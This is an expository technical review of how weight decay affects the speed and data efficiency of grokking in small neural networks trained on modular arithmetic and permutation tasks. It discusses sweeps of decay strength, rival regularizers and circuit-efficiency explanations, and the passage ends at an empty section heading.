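# Weight Decay and the Speed and Data Efficiency of Grokking

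## Grokking, weight decay and the 2022 comparison

Grokking is delayed generalization in neural networks. A network fits its training examples almost perfectly while its accuracy on unseen examples stays near chance. Then, often many thousands of training steps later, it starts to get the unseen examples right. Power, Burda and colleagues described the effect in *Grokking* (2022) and named it after a verb the novelist Robert Heinlein coined for understanding something completely. The team, then at OpenAI, found it by accident. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), one member went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run, and the network had become accurate on unseen data in the meantime.

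The 2022 paper also compared several ways of training such a network, and weight decay, which shrinks all of the network's weights a little at every step, improved generalization the most. This result leaves open whether weight decay would still do best if the alternatives were tuned as carefully. It also leaves open whether weight decay lets a network learn from less data or only helps it reach the same level of generalization sooner.

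### Filling in a table

Modular arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock, so on a twelve-hour clock 11 + 2 = 1. Power and colleagues used a clock with 97 positions, which gives 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible addition equations. The experimenter trains the network on a random selection of these equations and tests it on the rest. The training fraction is the share used for training. At a training fraction of 50%, the network learns from about 4,700 equations and has to work out the answers to about 4,700 others.

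The task is harder than it looks because the network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol. Nothing in the input indicates that 5 follows 4, or that either is a number. Power and colleagues compare the task to a Sudoku puzzle, since the network can work out what a symbol means only from the equations in which it appears.

A network can fit the training equations without learning any of this, by storing the answers one by one. Memorization here means near-perfect accuracy on the training set with poor accuracy on the held-out equations. Grokking occurs when a network stays in that state for a long time and then generalizes to the held-out equations. In the best-known example from the 2022 paper, Power and colleagues trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but held-out accuracy hardly moved until step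 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. The grokking delay is the number of steps between training accuracy becoming near-perfect and held-out accuracy catching up.

An experiment's training budget is the number of steps after which it stops. The budget affects measured data efficiency, meaning how small a training fraction is enough for generalization. A network trained on 30% of the table might fail to generalize after 100,000 steps but succeed after 300,000, so a figure for "data needed" means little without the budget.

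### What weight decay does

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. At each step, an optimizer changes every weight in the direction that reduces the loss, a measure of error on the training examples. The learning rate, η, controls the size of the change. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients (the slope of the loss with respect to that weight) and of their squares. It uses these averages to rescale the changes, so that a weight with consistently large gradients does not take correspondingly large steps.

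Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, added a separate shrinking term and called the result AdamW. In the form that most software now uses, one step is

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η · (Adam step)

where w is a weight and λ is the strength of the decay. Power and colleagues used η = 0.001 and λ = 1, so every step removed a thousandth of every weight. If the loss stopped pushing on some weight altogether, that weight would lose about 63% of its size in 1,000 steps and practically all of it in 10,000. Weights that keep reducing the loss get replenished as they shrink. The overall effect is to hold down the weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared weights.

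An older method with the same purpose adds a penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖², to the loss, where ‖w‖ is the weight norm. The gradient of that penalty is λw, so under plain gradient descent the penalty also shrinks each weight in proportion to its size. Loshchilov and Hutter prove that the two methods then take identical steps if λ is rescaled by the learning rate. They are not equivalent under Adam. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares the two updates. With the penalty, Adam divides λw by the typical size of past gradients, so weights with large gradients shrink less than the others. AdamW applies the shrinkage outside that division, so every weight shrinks by the same fraction. Loshchilov and Hutter also show that, for optimizers that rescale gradients unevenly in this way, no penalty strength reproduces true weight decay.

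The effect of a given λ depends on the formulation. In Loshchilov and Hutter's, the weights shrink by λ per step, without the learning-rate factor η, so λ = 1 would erase the existing weights at every step. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw* multiplies λ by the learning rate, and the 2022 setting of λ = 1 only makes sense under that convention. PyTorch's default is λ = 0.01, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives 0.1 as typical for training large language models. The weight decay that did so well in 2022 was therefore strong, at a hundred times the library default.

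Increasing weight decay helps only up to a point. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) describes four outcomes for small networks as weight decay increases. With too little, the network only memorizes. With more, it memorizes first and generalizes later. With still more, it generalizes without memorizing first, so the delay disappears. With too much, it learns nothing. Later sweeps, such as the one in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), also find a best strength, with worse results on either side.

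### The comparison on permutations

Power and colleagues ran the comparison on the multiplication table of S5, the group of all permutations (reorderings) of five objects, instead of on modular arithmetic. Multiplying two permutations means carrying out one and then the other. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), who later analyzed networks trained on this task in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, give worked examples with four objects, and five work the same way. Starting from 1 2 3 4 5, swapping the first and third places gives 3 2 1 4 5, and then reversing the whole row gives 5 4 1 2 3. Reversing first and then swapping gives 3 4 5 2 1, so the order of the two operations matters, unlike in addition. Five objects have 120 permutations, so the full table has 14,400 equations.

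The network was a small transformer, the type of architecture behind today's language models, with two layers and about 400,000 weights apart from those that encode the symbols. Power and colleagues gave each run a budget of 100,000 steps and repeated each experiment with three random seeds at every training fraction. They tried nine variants:

| Optimizer | What set the run apart |
|---|---|
| Adam | Minibatches: each step uses a random batch of at most 512 equations |
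| Adam | Full batch: each step uses the whole training set |
| Adam | Full batch, with random noise added to each update |
| Adam | Learning rate 0.0003 instead of 0.001 |
| Adam | Learning rate 0.003 |
| Adam | Dropout of 0.1, which randomly switches off a tenth of certain internal signals during training |
| Adam | Random noise of standard deviation 0.01 added to the weights |
| AdamW | Weight decay of 1 toward zero |
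| AdamW | Weight decay of 1 toward the network's initial weights |

The main text mentions full-batch and stochastic gradient descent, but every run on the list used Adam or AdamW. The comparison therefore does not test weight decay with plain gradient descent.

All nine variants reached 100% training accuracy within 1,000 to 10,000 steps, but they differed in how much data they needed to generalize within the training budget. Weight decay toward zero helped most, more than halving the number of samples needed compared with most of the other interventions. Decay toward the initial weights also worked, though somewhat less well. Noise helped too, whether it came from minibatches or from random numbers added to the weights or updates. Networks generalized only when the learning rate was within a fairly narrow range, about a factor of ten. Some networks with neither weight decay nor added noise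 still generalized when the training fraction was high.

Power and colleagues suggest that weight decay toward zero helps because it favors small weights, and near-zero weights happen to suit small algorithmic tasks. They think this explains only part of the advantage. Their reasoning seems to rest on the other AdamW run, in which decay pulled the weights toward their random initial values instead of zero and still helped. Restraining the weights must therefore have some benefit besides making them small, but Power and colleagues leave that benefit unexplained.

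They separately suggest that noise helps by steering training toward "flat" solutions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. As a preliminary check, they trained a batch of networks on S5 until about half had generalized. Networks in sharper regions of the loss tended to have lower accuracy on held-out equations, with a rank correlation of about −0.8. This strong association does not establish that flatness causes generalization, and the check did not compare weight decay with other interventions.

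### Less data, more time

In another experiment in the same paper, Power and colleagues measured training time directly. They again used S5, raised the budget to 500,000 steps, ran seven seeds, and recorded the median number of steps before accuracy on held-out equations first reached 99%. When the training set held between about 25% and 30% of the data, removing each percentage point (144 equations) raised that median by 40 to 50%. The increases compound, so going from 30% to 25% would multiply the median by between five and eight. The time to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and tended to fall as the set got smaller.

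Over a range of dataset sizes, the networks still reached a final accuracy of 100%, whereas in most machine learning a smaller training set lowers final accuracy. Data and training time were interchangeable to some extent. The experiment most likely used weight decay throughout, since λ = 1 was the default. There is no second curve for networks without weight decay, so the experiment did not directly test whether weight decay speeds up grokking.

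### How much the comparison can support

The 2022 comparison measured accuracy within a fixed budget of training steps, but later papers have often restated its result as a finding about speed. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) summarizes it as showing that regularization (any technique that discourages overfitting) improves how quickly grokking happens, with weight decay particularly effective. This reading is natural, because if one method generalizes from a given training fraction within 100,000 steps and another does not, the first was faster at that fraction. But the comparison can't show how much faster, since the slower method might have needed another 10,000 steps or might never have generalized. Other evidence is needed to determine whether the saving in data is fundamentally a saving in time.

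In a small follow-up, *Exploring Grokking*, Hu, Zhou and Yu (2024) repeated most of the variants on addition modulo 97 with a budget of only 1,800 steps, and weight decay again performed best. Elsewhere in the report, they trained what appears to be the same network, with the same decay, on 30% of the table. That run fit the training data by about step 200 but didn't reach 100% on the held-out equations until step 9,100, so it would have counted as a failure under the 1,800-step budget.

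Tuning is a more serious concern for the claim that weight decay beats the alternatives. Power and colleagues chose their default settings, including λ = 1, partly for how well they performed on S5, and then compared the methods on S5. They tested dropout at a single rate and each kind of noise at a single level, and they report no comparable search for better values. The learning rate was the only alternative they tested at three values, all without weight decay. The comparison therefore supports only the claim that well-chosen weight decay beat one version each of most alternatives on one task. The margin was large enough that the ranking could well survive fairer tuning, but this experiment can't show whether it would.

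Weight decay was not sufficient for generalization. Under the default settings, the network never generalized on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 within the training budget, even with 95% of the operation table in the training set. Weight decay is not necessary either, since Gromov got a simple two-layer network to grok modular arithmetic with plain gradient descent and no regularization.

The million-step division curve that most people associate with grokking also comes from a network trained without weight decay, so it doesn't show what weight decay does. Power and colleagues chose this setup, with Adam and a budget raised to a million steps, to emphasize how late generalization can begin. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) reran the division task without weight decay and saw much the same thing. Training accuracy was high by about step 300, but accuracy on held-out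 equations did not improve until after step 100,000. When they added weight decay, the network reached comparable accuracy much sooner, though they caution that the strength needs tuning.

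## Experiments that vary weight decay or pit it against other methods

The most direct way to measure how weight decay affects grokking speed is a sweep, which means training the same network many times and changing only λ. Manir and Rupa ran one of the more informative sweeps in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*. They trained on 20% of the addition table modulo 97, or about 1,880 equations. They measured the grokking delay from 99% training accuracy to 99% accuracy on the held-out equations, and stopped each run after 400,000 steps.

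Their first network was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain stack of layers without a transformer's attention mechanism. They trained it with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which the 2022 comparison left out. SGD follows the gradient without Adam's rescaling. At λ = 0.00001, all three seeds memorized the training data and none generalized. At 0.00005, one generalized, after a delay of 388,000 steps. The mean delay fell from 220,000 steps at λ = 0.0001 to 45,333 at 0.0005 and 25,333 at 0.001, so a tenfold increase in weight decay cut the delay almost ninefold. At 0.002, no seed could fit even the training set.

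### Sweeps with AdamW

Three sweeps used transformers trained with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001. Manir and Rupa repeated their experiment with a one-layer transformer. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) also used addition modulo 97, with ten seeds per value of λ. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) covers a network that learns modular addition and multiplication at once from half the data.

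| λ | Manir and Rupa's transformer: mean delay (3 seeds) | Ten-seed sweep: mean steps to grok | Two tasks at once: mean steps to grok addition (3 seeds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not run | not run | never |
| 0.01 | never | never | not run |
| 0.1 | 202,667 | 12,700 | 97,967 |
| 0.5 | 35,333 | 3,150 | 16,267 |
| 1.0 | 44,000 | 2,100 | 13,333 |
| 2.0 | 65,333 | 43,667 (3 of 10 seeds) | not run |
| 5.0 | 24,000 | never | not run |

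The networks, data and accuracy thresholds differ, so the numbers are only comparable within a column. The pattern is similar in all three columns up to λ = 1. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made grokking four to six times faster, but raising it from 0.5 to 1.0 made it at most 1.5 times faster, with no speedup in Manir and Rupa's runs.

"Never" in the table means that the network did not generalize within the training budget. Truong and colleagues stopped their runs at λ = 0.01 after 15,000 steps, although they let runs at λ = 2.0 continue past 40,000. Their networks needed 12,700 steps at λ = 0.1, so the runs at λ = 0.01 could easily have needed more than 15,000. Manir and Rupa's result at 0.01 is better evidence, because none of their three seeds generalized in 400,000 steps.

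The two sweeps gave conflicting results for strong decay. At λ = 5, all of Truong and colleagues' networks failed, while Manir and Rupa got their shortest average delay and concluded that 5 was the transformer's optimum. But when Manir and Rupa reran λ = 5 with five seeds, the mean delay was 50,800 steps, the same as with five seeds at λ = 1. Individual delays at λ = 1 ranged from 30,000 to 76,000 steps, so averages over three seeds are too noisy to rank the settings between 0.5 and 5. The transformer data do support a large gain up to about λ = 0.5, followed by a plateau.

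Two smaller results also link stronger weight decay to faster grokking. In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026), networks that learned three tasks together took about 157,000 steps at λ = 0.1 and about 25,000 at λ = 1. A larger network at λ = 1 took only 6,400 steps, about a quarter as many. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) describes 20 runs at five decay strengths from 0 to 2. Among the runs that grokked, those with stronger decay tended to generalize earlier.

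### Weight decay against other design choices

Manir and Rupa call weight decay the "dominant control parameter", and their study also lets us compare it with some other choices, such as the activation function, the simple nonlinear function that each neuron applies to its input. MLPs with the smooth GELU function had a mean delay of 45,600 steps, against 196,800 for the more angular ReLU, a factor of 4.3. On modular multiplication the factor was 3.8. The choice between an MLP and a transformer mattered less. The transformer's delay was 1.1 times the MLP's in one comparison and 1.9 times in another, and the ratio was higher in the second only because Manir and Rupa had moved the MLP to a better λ.

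These numbers only partly justify the word "dominant". Weight decay can vary over several orders of magnitude, and its effect looks larger when the starting value is worse. Across the whole range, it determined whether the network grokked at all, more consistently than either of the other choices did. But moving λ from 0.0005 to its best value shortened the MLP's delay by a factor of 1.8, much less than choosing GELU over ReLU did.

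Weight decay may also explain a result that Manir and Rupa attribute to depth. Their four-layer MLPs failed in all five seeds when λ was 0.002, and they suggest that networks of this depth need extra stabilization. But a wider four-layer MLP grokked in all five seeds with a higher learning rate and λ = 0.0005. Since λ = 0.002 also stopped the wider network from memorizing, excessive weight decay seems at least as likely a cause as depth.

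### Why a value of λ does not carry over between optimizers

The best λ for the MLP was 0.001, while the transformer did well anywhere from 0.5 up. Most of this gap comes from the optimizers. In PyTorch's version of SGD, one step without momentum is

w ← w − η(g + λw)

where g is the gradient of the loss. A weight stops changing when g = −λw. Once a network has fit its training data the gradients are tiny, so even a small λ is enough to pull the weights down. Adam's rescaling can keep its step (before multiplication by η) near 1 even then. Under AdamW the balance is therefore between a number of up to about 1 and λw, and a weight can hold out against the decay until its size is roughly 1/λ. At λ = 1 that leaves plenty of room for memorization. At λ = 5 the ceiling is about 0.2, which a wide network can perhaps tolerate better than a narrow one. Manir and Rupa's transformer was four times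 as wide as Truong and colleagues', and this could be why it survived λ = 5.

Truong and colleagues compared AdamW and SGD at the same learning rate (η = 0.001) and weight decay (λ = 1). Networks trained with AdamW grokked in all five seeds, after 1,760 steps on average. SGD failed in all five because the decay drove the weights almost to zero before the network had memorized anything.

A fairer comparison uses the product ηλ, the fraction of each weight that decay removes per step. For the MLP's best setting, with a learning rate of 0.03, this is 0.03 × 0.001 = 0.00003. Manir and Rupa also used momentum of 0.9, which repeats part of each update in later steps and multiplies its total effect by about ten. If the decay passed through the momentum, as it does in PyTorch's SGD, the effective rate was about 0.0003 per step. The transformer's weights decayed at 0.0005 per step at λ = 0.5. So although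 the two values of λ differ 500-fold, the decay rates differ by less than a factor of two.

The delay before grokking can vary widely even when the product ηλ is fixed, although Truong and colleagues describe ηλ as controlling it. In their runs, grokking took 12,700 steps with η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 1, it took about 100,000 steps, and one seed in five did not grok. Presumably a lower learning rate slows the learning of the general solution as well as the decay of the weights. A sweep of λ at one learning rate therefore finds the best λ for that learning rate only.

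### Whether a network groks at all

Some experiments measure how often networks generalize rather than how fast. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a language model of about 12,000 parameters on 80% of the addition table modulo 10. A run counted as successful if its accuracy on held-out sums ever reached 70%. The success rate was 20% without weight decay, 27% at λ = 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and zero at 1.0.

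The paper reports ten seeds for each value, but ten runs cannot produce a rate of 27%. That figure probably comes from a separate experiment in the paper, in which Ootani ran 300 seeds at λ = 0.01 and 81 succeeded. In another, 86 of 100 seeds succeeded at λ = 0.1. The increase in success rate between those two values is therefore well supported, but the difference between no decay and λ = 0.01 could be chance. These networks generalized soon after memorizing, so the experiment is better evidence about how reliably networks generalize than about long delays.

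The same rise and collapse appears in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), on addition modulo 31. With Adam, every run with weight decay up to 0.003 grokked, and no run without it generalized within 15,000 passes through the data. At 0.01, the networks could not fit the training set. The same value was too weak to produce grokking in two of the AdamW sweeps above, so here too λ does not transfer reliably between setups.

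Whether a network groks at λ = 0 also depends on the setup. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) looked for the smallest transformer that consistently memorizes modular division before generalizing. They trained on half of the table, with five seeds at each of seven weight decay strengths from 0 to 3. Even with no weight decay, they found such a size for at least two of the six moduli they tried. However, they counted any positive delay between memorization and generalization, so these runs may not resemble the long plateaus of the 2022 paper.

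### Replacing weight decay with other regularizers

In an early test of the alternatives, *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the addition table, for up to 40,000 steps. With weight decay of λ = 1, the model generalized after about 10,000 steps. Without weight decay, it did not grok.

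Nanda and colleagues then replaced weight decay with other regularizers, using three seeds per setting. Dropout produced grokking in all three seeds at rates of 0.2 and 0.5, but they do not report the same result at 0.8. An L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss, never produced grokking at strengths of 1, 10 or 100. They suggest that dropout and weight decay both push a network to spread its computation over many neurons, which the general solution for modular addition requires, while an L1 penalty pushes it to use few.

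Dropout can therefore substitute for weight decay on this task, though it seems to be slower. Nanda and colleagues note that the dropout networks took much longer to grok. Those with a dropout rate of 0.2 ended at about 99.6% accuracy instead of 100%. The failure of the L1 penalty is harder to interpret, because the weakest penalty they tried was 1 and Adam rescaled its gradient, whereas AdamW applies weight decay separately from the gradient. A weaker penalty, or one applied separately, might have worked.

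According to the same appendix, more weight decay makes grokking faster, but the times given in the same sentence show the opposite: around 3,000 steps at λ = 0.3, 5,000 to 10,000 at λ = 1, and 20,000 at λ = 3. The caption of the accompanying figure agrees with the claim. Most likely the first and last times are swapped, which would also fit the other sweeps at moderate strengths.

Nanda and colleagues also varied the size of the table. Training on 30% of it gives about 840 equations with a modulus of 53, compared with about 3,800 with a modulus of 113. Networks trained on the smaller set never generalized at λ = 1 but did at λ = 5. Nanda and colleagues speculate that a small training set takes less weight to memorize, so only stronger decay makes the general solution preferable. With a modulus of 401 and the same 30%, networks generalized immediately at every decay strength from 0.3 to 8.

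Stronger decay thus let a network generalize within the budget from a dataset that was too small at λ = 1. But not every network needs stronger decay on a small table. Truong and colleagues also used a modulus of 53, and their networks grokked at λ = 1 after about 2,300 steps.

### Grokfast and other rivals

Several newer methods aim to make grokking faster. Grokfast, from 2024, keeps a running average of past gradients and adds an amplified copy of it to each new gradient. This boosts the parts of the gradient that change slowly, on the theory that they drive generalization. Manir and Rupa cite a reported speed-up of more than 50 times. In the sweeps of λ above, the speed-up between any two settings that both grokked was far smaller.

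Grokfast's 50-fold speed-up is relative to a network trained without weight decay, which took about 40,000 steps to grok. With weight decay, similar networks can grok in about 2,000 steps, as Truong and colleagues' did at λ = 1. A 50-fold speed-up cuts 40,000 steps to 800, so Grokfast might be only about two or three times faster than a baseline with well-chosen weight decay. This estimate is rough because it combines different experiments, but it suggests that weight decay alone can provide a large part of the 50-fold speed-up.

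*How to Tame Grokking* (2026) compares weight decay directly with Grokfast, trying five settings of each. With the best weight decay, λ = 1, grokking took 27,200 steps on average, compared with 372,100 for Grokfast at its best amplification strength. The weight-decay runs varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 43,900 steps, but the gap between the averages is much larger.

The comparison was not quite even, because all the Grokfast runs used λ = 0.1, a tenth of the value that worked best for weight decay alone, and only one value of the setting that controls how far back the gradient average reaches. Raising λ tenfold helped much more than adding Grokfast at λ = 0.1. The two methods can be used together, but Grokfast was not tested at λ = 1.

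The paper's own method, Geometric Dimensionality Regularization, acts on the geometry of the network's internal representations instead of on its weights. Networks trained with it grokked substantially faster than those trained with weight decay or the other rival method. This is the clearest evidence against calling weight decay the most effective way to speed up grokking in general, because weight decay was set to the best of five values. However, the result comes from a single experimental setting, in the same paper that introduced the winning method.

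Other methods change how the optimizer computes updates. Muon replaces the update to each weight matrix with one that has roughly equal strength in all directions, and NeuralGrok trains a small auxiliary network to transform the gradients. A speed-up over AdamW from either method is evidence against weight decay only if the AdamW baseline uses a well-chosen λ. PyTorch's default of 0.01 would make a very weak baseline, since neither Manir and Rupa's transformer nor Truong and colleagues' grokked at that value within its training budget.

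## Evidence from inside trained networks, and what it says about data

Accuracy curves show when a network generalizes, but not what changes inside it during the long plateau beforehand. Nanda and colleagues worked out how one of their trained networks does its arithmetic, then looked for the same mechanism earlier in training. The network was the one-layer transformer from the previous section, trained on addition modulo 113 with λ = 1. Each step used the whole training set, so one step was one epoch (a full pass through the training data).

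### How the network adds

The network turns addition into rotation. Imagine the numbers 0 to 112 spaced evenly around a circle. Turning through the angle for a and then through the angle for b lands on a + b, and a total above 112 wraps around automatically. The network represents each number by the sine and cosine of its angle, and combines them using the trigonometric identities for sums of angles. It then gives every possible answer c a score, called a logit, built from terms of the form

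cos(w(a + b − c)), where w = 2πk/113

The whole number k sets the size of the turn for each number. The cosine peaks at the right answer because the angle there is zero or a whole number of turns.

A single value of k gives some wrong answers nearly the same score as the correct one. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99, so adding the two scores clearly separates it from the correct answer. This network used five values of k, which Nanda and colleagues call its key frequencies.

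The explanation was tested by deleting parts of the network's output. Removing the key frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. Four more networks, trained from different random seeds, used the same method with other frequencies. These results would be hard to explain if the network were doing something else.

The same deletions give two ways to follow the mechanism during training:

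- Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the output. It is low once the rotation circuit can answer by itself.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training equations after deleting the key frequencies. It is low when the network can answer those equations without the circuit, which means it has memorized them.

Both measures depend on knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, so they work only in hindsight.

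### Memorization, circuit formation and cleanup

Up to about epoch 1,400, the training loss and the excluded loss fall together while the restricted loss stays high. The network is memorizing and does not yet use the rotation circuit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that weight decay mainly limits how large the weights grow in this phase. Larger weights would make the memorized answers more confident and reduce the loss further, but growth stops once the weight decay penalty balances that gain.

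From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, accuracy, training loss and held-out loss are all flat. During this period, the restricted loss begins to fall and the excluded loss rises, so the network is relying less on stored answers and more on rotation. The sum of the squared weights also falls. Nanda and colleagues infer that weight decay probably drives the shift to rotation, because rotation can fit the training equations equally well with smaller weights.

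Cleanup runs from epoch 9,400 to about 14,000. The weight norm drops sharply, and the proposed explanation is that weight decay is removing the now-unneeded memorization. Held-out loss doesn't fall suddenly until this phase. The circuit responsible for grokking has been growing for thousands of epochs by then, but the leftover memorization was spoiling its answers on unseen equations, which is why grokking looks abrupt from outside.

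The evidence for weight decay's role in these phases varies in quality. The falling weight norm is a correlation. Weight decay may be pushing the network toward the rotation circuit, but the weights could also shrink because the network formed a more efficient circuit for some other reason.

The runs without weight decay, which never grokked, directly test circuit formation. In a typical run the excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the rotation circuit did not form. So in this setup the circuit forms within 40,000 epochs only with weight decay or a substitute such as dropout. These runs can't test cleanup, because a network without the circuit never reaches that phase. Testing cleanup would require switching weight decay off around epoch 9,400 and checking whether the memorized answers persist.

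### Why the generalizing circuit needs less weight

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) developed the idea of an efficient circuit into a theory with testable predictions. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from a small weight norm. On their account, grokking happens when a network learns a memorizing circuit quickly and a more efficient generalizing circuit slowly. Weight decay then gradually shifts the network from the memorizing circuit to the generalizing one.

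They first built a toy simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one memorizing and one generalizing, and used gradient descent to adjust the strength of each. The simulation reproduced the delay in generalization. It never generalized when they made the generalizing table less efficient, and it generalized without a delay when they let both tables grow at the same speed.

Which circuit is more efficient should depend on the amount of data. A memorizing circuit has to store another answer for every equation added to the training set, so it needs more weight to produce equally confident outputs. The rotation circuit already gives the right answer to a new equation and needs no extra weight. With only a handful of equations, memorizing presumably takes less weight. The critical dataset size is the larger number of equations at which both circuits need the same weight. Weight decay moves the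 network toward generalization when the dataset is larger than this and toward memorization when it is smaller.

Varma and colleagues checked the premise by measuring each kind of circuit on its own. They got pure memorizers by training networks on random labels, which offer no pattern to learn. They got pure generalizers by using large training sets and keeping networks whose logits came almost entirely from the rotation method. The memorizers needed a larger weight norm to produce logits of a given size as the dataset grew, while the generalizers needed the same norm at every dataset size. The results for both varied considerably with the random seed.

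### Why λ should not change the critical size

The theory also predicts that the critical dataset size is the same for any nonzero λ. A simplified model in the same paper shows why. Let s_gen and s_mem be the strengths of the two circuits, and let P_gen and P_mem be the weight norm that each needs to reach a strength of 1. Scaling every weight in a simple network by c scales the output by c^κ, where κ depends on the number of layers, so a circuit of strength s needs a norm of s^(1/κ) · P. The cost from weight decay is then

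(λ/2) · [(s_gen^(1/κ) · P_gen)² + (s_mem^(1/κ) · P_mem)²]

The model assumes that both circuits give the same outputs on the training data, so the training loss depends only on the total strength, s_gen + s_mem. For a given total, the best split is whichever makes the expression in square brackets smallest. λ multiplies the whole bracket, so it has no effect on the split. If κ is below 2, the result is

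s_gen / s_mem = (P_mem / P_gen)^(2κ/(2−κ))

Suppose κ = 1.2, as in the toy simulation, and memorizing takes twice the norm that generalizing does. The exponent is then 3, so the generalizing circuit ends up 2³ = 8 times as strong as the memorizing one. If the two circuits need equal norms, they end up equally strong at any λ. If κ is 2 or more, the more efficient circuit takes over completely, regardless of λ.

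A larger λ reduces the total strength and can change how long the network takes to settle, but the model describes only the final state. It also treats weight decay as a penalty added to the loss, whereas the experiments used AdamW, whose weight decay is not exactly equivalent to any such penalty. The prediction therefore needed testing on real networks.

### Making a network ungrok

Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full addition table until they had learned the general solution, then continued training them on a small subset. If the subset is below the critical size, the network should go back to memorizing, an effect they call ungrokking. The network already has the generalizing circuit when training on the subset begins, so the time needed to discover that circuit doesn't affect the result.

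Ungrokking did occur, with accuracy on the equations left out of the subset falling from high to near zero over a narrow range of subset sizes. The curves for different values of λ almost coincided. On most of the other modular arithmetic and permutation tasks tested, the drop also came at the same subset size regardless of λ.

This is good evidence that once a network has the general solution, λ has little effect on how much data it needs to keep it. Learning the solution from scratch may take more data. Some networks that ungrokked to about 70% accuracy had 800 to 1,000 equations left, but one trained from scratch finished at a similar accuracy with about 2,000. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical dataset size "oversimplified", since the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds. The ungrokking experiment does not show whether λ affects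 the larger amount of data that a new network needs.

### When a time saving looks like a data saving

These results change how one should read the 2022 claim that weight decay more than halves the data needed. Power and colleagues used a fixed budget, which can make a faster method look like one that needs less data. Results on addition modulo 113 show how misleading a budget can be:

| Share of the table used for training | Longest training | Result | Source |
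|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (about 3,830 equations) | 40,000 epochs | Grokked after about 10,000 epochs | Nanda and colleagues |
| 20% (about 2,550) | 40,000 epochs | No grokking | Nanda and colleagues |
| 12–16% (1,500 to 2,050) | Millions of epochs | Some networks generalized fully | Varma and colleagues |

The networks that failed with 20% of the table most likely needed more training time. In the third row, Varma and colleagues used the same network size, learning rate and, by default, λ, but trained for far longer. Their result contradicts the conclusion one might draw from the first two rows alone, that the network needs somewhere between 20% and 30% of the table.

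The runs in the third row came from a search for networks whose two circuits are about equally efficient. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes. At least six ended with middling accuracy on held-out equations, which they call semi-grokking. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs and then generalized completely. One network trained on 1,532 equations reached about 55% accuracy after 8 million epochs and 100% after about 18 million, 450 times as many epochs as Nanda and colleagues allowed.

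If a higher λ made grokking five times faster without changing the data needed at convergence, it would still appear to save data when the number of training steps is fixed. It would succeed at some training fractions where the slower setting needed more steps than were allowed. On S5, where each percentage point of data removed added 40 to 50% to the training time, a fivefold speed-up would allow grokking with four or five percentage points less data in the same number of steps. Giving the slower setting five times as many steps would erase the difference.

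This does not fully explain the 2022 result. Halving the data is a much larger saving than four or five points, although that comparison was between λ = 1 and no weight decay, where the difference in speed can be much greater than fivefold. Also, the critical-size argument applies only to networks with some weight decay. It predicts that raising λ from 0.1 to 1 saves no data at convergence, but makes no such prediction for raising it from zero to 1. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself weakly favors efficient circuits, and that weight decay adds to this tendency. If so, networks without weight decay may mostly be slower. But this is speculation, and they may also need more data.

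### The modulus-53 result

The modulus-53 networks in the previous section are the most direct evidence against the prediction, since they generalized at λ = 5 but never at λ = 1. Nanda and colleagues' explanation is that a small training set needs stronger decay to favor the general solution. This conflicts with the theory of Varma and colleagues, in which λ does not affect which solution is favored.

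The limited number of training epochs could explain the result. Grokking time rises faster than exponentially as the dataset shrinks, so if the 840 or so training equations were only a little above the critical size for this table, generalization at λ = 1 could take far more than 40,000 epochs. Weights also decay five times as fast at λ = 5. Truong and colleagues' networks grokked at λ = 1 with the same modulus, so λ = 1 is not inherently too weak for the task, though their setup was different.

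The budget explanation seems more likely, given how long some of the modulus-113 runs took, but these runs are not enough to confirm it. One test that needs fairly little compute would be to take a network that has grokked at λ = 5 and continue training it on the same equations at λ = 1. If it stays accurate, training at λ = 1 was probably just slow. If it goes back to memorizing, λ does shift the critical size.

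Nanda and colleagues also found a case where the training budget may matter less. With a modulus of 401 and λ = 1, networks trained on 10% of the table (about 16,000 equations) never generalized, while those trained on 20% did so immediately. Testing stronger decay at 10% would have been useful, but they did not try it. A full answer requires training new networks across many combinations of λ and training fraction, long enough for the slowest to finish. Near the critical dataset size, each run could take millions of steps.

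### Language models with limited data

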